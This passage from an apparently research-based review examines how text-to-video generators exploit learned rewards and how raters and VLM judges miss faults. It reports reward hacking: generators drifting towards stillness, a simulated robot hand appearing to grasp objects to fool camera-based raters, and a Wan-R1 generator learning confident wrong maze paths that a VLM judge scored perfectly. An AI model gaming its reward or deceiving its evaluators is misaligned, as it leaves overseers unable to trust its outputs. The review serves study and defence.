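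*CoRe* therefore stops pushing a generated clip's score higher once it matches the score of the preferred video for the same prompt, which happened in 44% of steps. This kept dynamic degree at 69.44 after 100 steps, compared with 56.94 for the fixed target. A further term pulls the clip's features towards those of the preferred video and raised dynamic degree by another 12 to 15 points. The paper attributes this gain to the generator copying the preferred video's camera and object movement. Most of the added motion thus comes from imitation, while the refitted reward mainly preserves existing motion.

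The reported gains are hard to assess because the main results and the appendix differ. The VBench total rose from 83.96 to 84.92. In the main comparison of versions, *CoRe* has a dynamic degree of 86.72 and averages 84.05 over six quality metrics, against 68.06 and 81.38 for the original generator. But the appendix, which is described as covering every run, lists only two runs of the full method. Both have imaging quality of about 61. Their dynamic degrees, 81.9 and 84.7, are still well above the original generator's, but their averages over the six metrics, 81.0 and 81.4, are no better.

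### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| More rewards | Whenever a shortcut raises one reward, it lowers another by enough to cancel the gain |
| Changing weights | The scores themselves reveal which reward is still a useful guide |
| Refitting the reward | The new training examples teach the reward model which of the generator's current clips are good |
| Penalising drift | The pretrained generator rarely makes the clips that exploit the reward |

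Adding rewards fails when they miss the same flaw, as with the shaken picture that scored well on both consistency and motion. Changing the weights can increase the influence of an exploited reward. When a generator starts exploiting a reward, some clips in a group do so and others don't, so their scores spread out and the average rises. TaRoS's formula gives that reward more weight in response to both changes.

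Refitting supplies examples from the right region, but *CoRe* labels every generated clip as worse than the preferred video without consulting human raters, so the label is wrong if the generated clip is better. New human ratings would solve this, but their cost makes frequent refitting impractical.

Choi and colleagues note that training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ ideally makes each clip's new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the clip's reward. Suppose that 1% of a generator's clips are nearly still and have a reward 0.1 higher than the rest. Their share grows to 7% with $\beta=0.05$ and to 60% with $\beta=0.02$. The penalty restrains good changes just as much, because a better kind of clip with the same reward would spread at the same rate. It also offers little protection against stillness, since pretrained generators already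 make many static clips.

Ye and colleagues also count relative advantages, such as GRPO's, among the safeguards because they make training less sensitive to a reward's scale. This helps stabilize training, but a clip that the reward wrongly ranks first still gets the largest advantage.

Developers can also stop training early. In *Diffusion-DRF (2026)*, fine-tuning against VideoReward improved a generator at first and then gradually made it worse, while fine-tuning against the image reward PickScore soon pushed it far below its starting level. Stopping at the right moment would have kept the early gains from VideoReward. To find that moment, developers need a measure other than the reward being optimised, such as dynamic degree alongside viewers' comparisons of clips from successive checkpoints.

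## When the raters themselves are fooled

Better features and more ratings can bring a reward closer to its raters, but they can't correct what the raters get wrong. Write $q$ for the score that raters would give a clip if they noticed everything that matters to them, $b$ for the effect of what they overlook, and $e$ for the difference between the reward and their actual ratings. The reward is then

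$$r=q+b+e$$

Calibration shrinks $e$, but even a perfect fit leaves $b$ unchanged. A program that maximises $r$ will therefore favour clips with a large $b$, which look better than they are.

Viewers rejected the half-rate edits that Li and colleagues' composite preferred, so their ratings contained the information needed to fix the reward. When raters overlook a fault, the reward needs a different repair, because more ratings of the same kind would only repeat the mistake and testing the reward's agreement with the raters would not reveal it.

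OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from work by Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, a network learned a reward from their choices, and the robot trained against that reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easy to judge. They had to change the picture because raters would have made the same mistake in further comparisons from the same view.

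### Clean clips against lively ones

Human choices can also mislead training even when the raters have missed nothing. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu team behind TVGE or *WorldReasonBench*) studied the pairs of clips used for direct preference optimisation. Developers usually generate both clips for a prompt from independent noise, so the clips differ in many ways at once. Labellers often choose a clean but nearly still clip over one that has the requested motion and a distorted limb.

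A rater can reasonably choose the clip with less motion, but training mistakenly treats every way it differs from the other clip as desirable, including the lack of motion.

To separate motion from flaws, Wu and colleagues built pairs with matching motion. They took a real video $x$, mixed it with two different samples of noise, and had the generator clean up both mixtures:

$$x^{(i)}=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^{(i)},\qquad i=1,2$$

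When $\eta$ is between 0.65 and 0.8, enough of the original remains to determine the course of the motion, but details such as hands and textures vary. This means a labeller can no longer avoid flaws by choosing the stiller clip.

The matched clips also line up in time, so labellers could compare them second by second. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment. A single label for the whole five seconds would have rewarded the winner's bad moments along with its good ones.

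The table shows the results for one generator. Dynamic degree comes from VBench, on two sets of prompts that call for difficult motion. The other two scores come from VisionReward, on the first set.

| Training data | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Text alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained generator) | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.770 | 0.192 |
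| Independent pairs, one label each | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.867 | 0.371 |
| Matched pairs, one label each | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.843 | 0.341 |
| Matched pairs, one label per second | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.863 | 0.376 |

Training on ordinary, independent pairs lowered the generator's dynamic degree on MotionBench by 11 points. Matching the motion within each pair recovered most of that loss but reduced quality. Labelling each second of the matched pairs recovered the rest of the motion and the lost quality. In a user study, people also found more motion in clips from the version trained with per-second labels than in clips from the version trained on independent pairs, and rated the two about equally in other respects. The per-second version used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but labelling them took about as much time.

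Wu and colleagues also flipped 40% of the per-second labels at random. Visual quality fell from 0.376 to 0.250, but dynamic degree on VideoJAM-bench fell only from 85.38 to 84.27. Random mistakes weaken what a generator learns without pushing it towards stillness. The labels on independent pairs had no deliberate errors but reduced motion more, because their bias always favoured stillness.

### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

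*WorldJen* shows how much ordinary raters differ. Seven annotators made 2,696 choices covering 750 pairs of clips made by six generators from 50 prompts. They could not declare a tie, and the vote buttons stayed locked for the first ten seconds of viewing. On average, two annotators agreed on 66.9% of the pairs they had both judged.

No reward can match all of these votes, because it can pick only one clip from each pair. If a share $p$ of people prefers clip A, the best a reward can do is pick the majority's favourite. The probabilities that it matches a randomly chosen person, and that two such people match each other, are

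$$\text{best accuracy}=\max(p,\,1-p),\qquad \text{agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If every pair were equally divisive, 66.9% agreement would mean that 79% of people prefer the more popular clip, so a perfect reward would predict 79% of votes. At the other extreme, if people were unanimous about a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 67%. The true limit lies between these values if the annotators are typical of the people whose votes the reward has to predict.

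*WorldJen* also used these votes to fit weights for a VLM judge's scores on 16 dimensions. On 1,043 votes about prompts left out of the fit, the weighted score picked the preferred clip 62.6% of the time. That is 12.6 points above chance, while the best possible reward would be only 17 to 29 points above chance.

Taking the majority of several votes per pair raises the highest accuracy a reward can reach. If 79% of people prefer the better clip in every pair, a perfect reward would match a single person's vote 79% of the time and the majority of three people 89% of the time. Accuracy against majority votes therefore isn't comparable with accuracy against single votes.

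Little of the disagreement seems to come from carelessness. One annotator, a co-author of the paper, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice in 89.7% of them. If the others were as consistent, most of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in what people value or notice.

However, raters can agree and still be wrong. If seven people all miss the same fault, they agree perfectly, and a reward that copies them can score 100%. *WorldJen*'s fit also gave dynamic degree a weight of zero. *WorldJen* cautions that this means only that the dimension added no information beyond the others, but the fitted score would not directly penalize a generator trained on it for producing videos with less motion.

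### What viewers and VLM judges miss

Several recent studies measure how often raters miss faults whose presence the researchers already knew about. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, tested 16 untrained viewers on physical realism. (The Zhang team behind *KVPO* is a different one.) Half of the clips were real. The other half came from five generators, and the researchers had first checked that these clips contained clear physical faults. Viewers called a clip realistic unless they saw a clear fault. Zhang and colleagues report the difference between two shares:

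$$J=\pi_R-\pi_G$$

where $\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers called realistic and $\pi_G$ is the same share for the faulty ones. With equal numbers of both, the share of correct answers is $(1+J)/2$.

For clips filmed from outside the action, $J$ was between 24.9% and 37.1%, depending on the generator. At those values, viewers who accepted 90% of the real clips would also have accepted between 53% and 65% of the faulty ones, though Zhang and colleagues describe the detection as reliable. Viewers did much better on first-person clips of kitchen work, where $J$ was between 48.4% and 61.8%.

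The ten VLM judges in the same study did worse, and the gap was largest on first-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed more than 74% of the faulty outside views and about 90% of the faulty first-person views. Showing it ten frames per second instead of one lowered its $J$ on one generator's clips from 13.7% to 8.1%. Giving other judges more time to reason changed their $J$ by less than two points.

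Researchers can play a video backwards to test whether raters notice an unambiguous fault. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second everyday clips, once in each direction. The viewers mistook 39% of the reversed clips for normal ones, but only 9% of the normal clips for reversed ones. They had the most difficulty with repetitive movements, which often look natural in both directions.

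Matta and colleagues then kept 212 clips of events that are hard to reverse, such as falls and explosions, and on which people had largely agreed. People were right about these clips 89.2% of the time, and the best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 61.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 60.6% even when given all 30 frames per second, and GPT-4o labeled 87% of the clips "forward". The gap between people and models is real, but it would be smaller on ordinary footage because people find these clips easy.

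Two further studies asked people whether clips were real or generated. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 people on five-second clips, and *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) used 18 real and 18 generated clips. The next table puts all the results on one scale, where guessing scores 50%.

| Question | Study | People | Best VLM judge |
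|---|---|---|---|
| Physically realistic? (outside view) | Zhang and colleagues | 62–69% | 60% |
| Physically realistic? (first-person view) | Zhang and colleagues | 74–81% | 55% |
| Played forwards? (all clips) | Earlier experiment | 76% | not tested |
| Played forwards? (easy clips) | Matta and colleagues | 89% | 61% |
| Real or generated? | Shi and colleagues | 66% | not tested |
| Real or generated? | Sarfraz and colleagues | 60% | not tested |

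The last two rows are weaker evidence about missed faults, because a generated clip may have no faults. Shi and colleagues also tracked where people looked, which helps explain the misses. In one generated clip, a stick pokes a balloon, which bursts, while the single stick on the apparatus turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI looked more at the stick. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly past while a tennis ball turns from green to brown, and the people fooled by it spent more time looking elsewhere. A labeller asked which of two clips is better probably follows the main event, much like the people who only had to describe the clip.

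VLM judges have a different weakness. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRAVL* that most VLMs take a few widely spaced frames and process each one separately with a network trained on still images, which loses much of the information about how things move. That would explain why more frames and longer reasoning help so little. In a test described in *ArrowGEV* (2026), the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to find events such as a door opening, and it still reported them in reversed footage, where the door closes.

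All of these judges date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. But Claude Opus 4.8, the judge in Li and colleagues' editing study, rejected frozen edits and still scored half-rate copies as highly as the originals.

### Confident movement through the wrong maze path

A judge's mistakes do more harm when its scores are used to train a generator. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mazes, where a program can check the answer. The generator had to turn a picture of a maze into a video of a ball moving from start to goal. It had already learned from example solutions and was then trained further with GRPO, using eight videos per maze.

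In one version, the reward came directly from a VLM judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had to assess whether the video solved the maze. The reward and the rater were thus the same, so the fit between them was perfect. The other versions computed the reward from the ball's path. A tracking program followed the ball and compared its steps with the correct route. The full reward was

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\text{progress}}+0.2\,R_{\text{maze}}$$

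$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{progress}}$ is the share of the route completed before the first wrong step, and $R_{\text{maze}}$ measures how well the video preserves the walls. On a ten-step route, a ball that first goes wrong at step seven scores 0.6 for progress and 0 for the exact path. If it scores 0.95 for the walls, its total is 0.49, compared with 0.99 for a complete solution.

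| Reward on regular mazes | Followed the exact path | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| VLM judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Exact path only | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Progress and exact path | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training against the judge made the generator worse than it was at the start. It learned to show the ball moving smoothly and purposefully along plausible but wrong routes. The judge gave one such video a perfect score and wrote that it had no glitches, although glitches were plainly visible. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge responded to signs of purposeful movement instead of checking the route. The judge was a small model, so the result doesn't show that a stronger one would fail as badly.

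Liu and colleagues write that a reward for exact solutions alone brings little improvement because the model rarely earns it, but their table shows that this reward produced nearly all of the gain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes. If so, adding the progress term produced only two more exact solutions.

Computed rewards can also have gaps. Liu and colleagues included the wall term because a generator could otherwise shorten its route by removing walls. Even with this term, the score for keeping the scene unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. The path reward worked much better than the judge on regular mazes, but on mazes with curved paths, exact solutions fell from 56.9% to 47.9%.

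### Helping raters see more

Slower viewing is the simplest way to catch brief faults. For the main part of *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues had 90 people with science or engineering degrees examine videos in slow motion and mark each fault to a tenth of a second. Two people annotated each video independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They found at least one fault in 83.3% of the generated third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. The annotators were also trained and told to look for faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of slow motion. Using three people per video is expensive for the amount of data that reward models need.

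Asking people to search for faults could make the bias against motion worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, untrained viewers distinguished faulty clips from real ones more easily when the action was fast, which suggests that generators make more visible mistakes in fast scenes. A labeller who studies every frame will therefore find more faults in a sprint than in a portrait. Closer inspection is safer when both clips in a pair have the same motion, as in *DenseDPO*.

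Short segments help VLM judges considerably. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT o3 whole five-second clips, it agreed with people's choices 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. On one-second segments it reached 70.0%, and a majority vote over the segments raised its accuracy on whole clips to 70.6%. A generator trained on these segment labels came close to one trained on human labels, although it used 5.5 times as many videos. But a judge that sees one second at a time can't notice inconsistencies between segments, such as a cup that vanishes and returns two seconds later with a different handle.

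A judge may also overlook less if it has to answer specific questions. *PhyMetric* (2026) replaces a general question about whether a video's physics is right with eight yes-or-no questions that experts wrote for each scene. Its annotators don't need to be physicists, because the questions concern consequences that an informed viewer can see. These questions can only catch faults their writers anticipated. The wording can also give the answer away, as Motamed and colleagues found when they tested an earlier set of multiple-choice questions on language models that could not see the videos. For their own test, they rewrote the answers until guessing from the text no longer worked.

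A judge's scores depend on the frames it sees as well as the questions it answers. *WorldJen* asks its judge ten questions about each dimension, but for motion smoothness, flicker and physics it shows the judge about 12 frames from the first two seconds. The paper argues that such faults are most apparent at the start. The clips last five to eight seconds, so a hand that passes through a table in the fourth second can't affect those scores.

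When a program can compute the correct answer, a developer doesn't have to rely on human or model raters to notice an error. A counting program might have caught the wrong number of sandwiches that Gemini missed in a TVGE clip, and a tracker can test whether a ball keeps its colour. But each check covers only one property and makes its own errors, so a generator trained against it may learn to exploit those errors instead of the judge's.

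Raters who took no part in the fit offer a broader check only if they make different mistakes from the raters who did. People missed 39% of the reversed clips, so two viewers whose mistakes were independent would both miss about 15%. If the same clips fool them both, such as clips of repetitive movement, both could miss nearly all of the 39%. *WorldJen* had Claude Sonnet repeat part of Gemini's work, and the two judges ranked the six generators in the same order, which makes it less likely that the ranking is specific to Gemini. But both models received the same frames, so neither could detect a fault that occurred between those frames.

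No program can establish that the light in a scene is beautiful or that a dancer moves gracefully, so for most aesthetic judgements the raters' reactions are the standard. A developer can still check whether those reactions last by asking the same people again after a second viewing, or by showing the clips to viewers who have not spent the day comparing hundreds of others.
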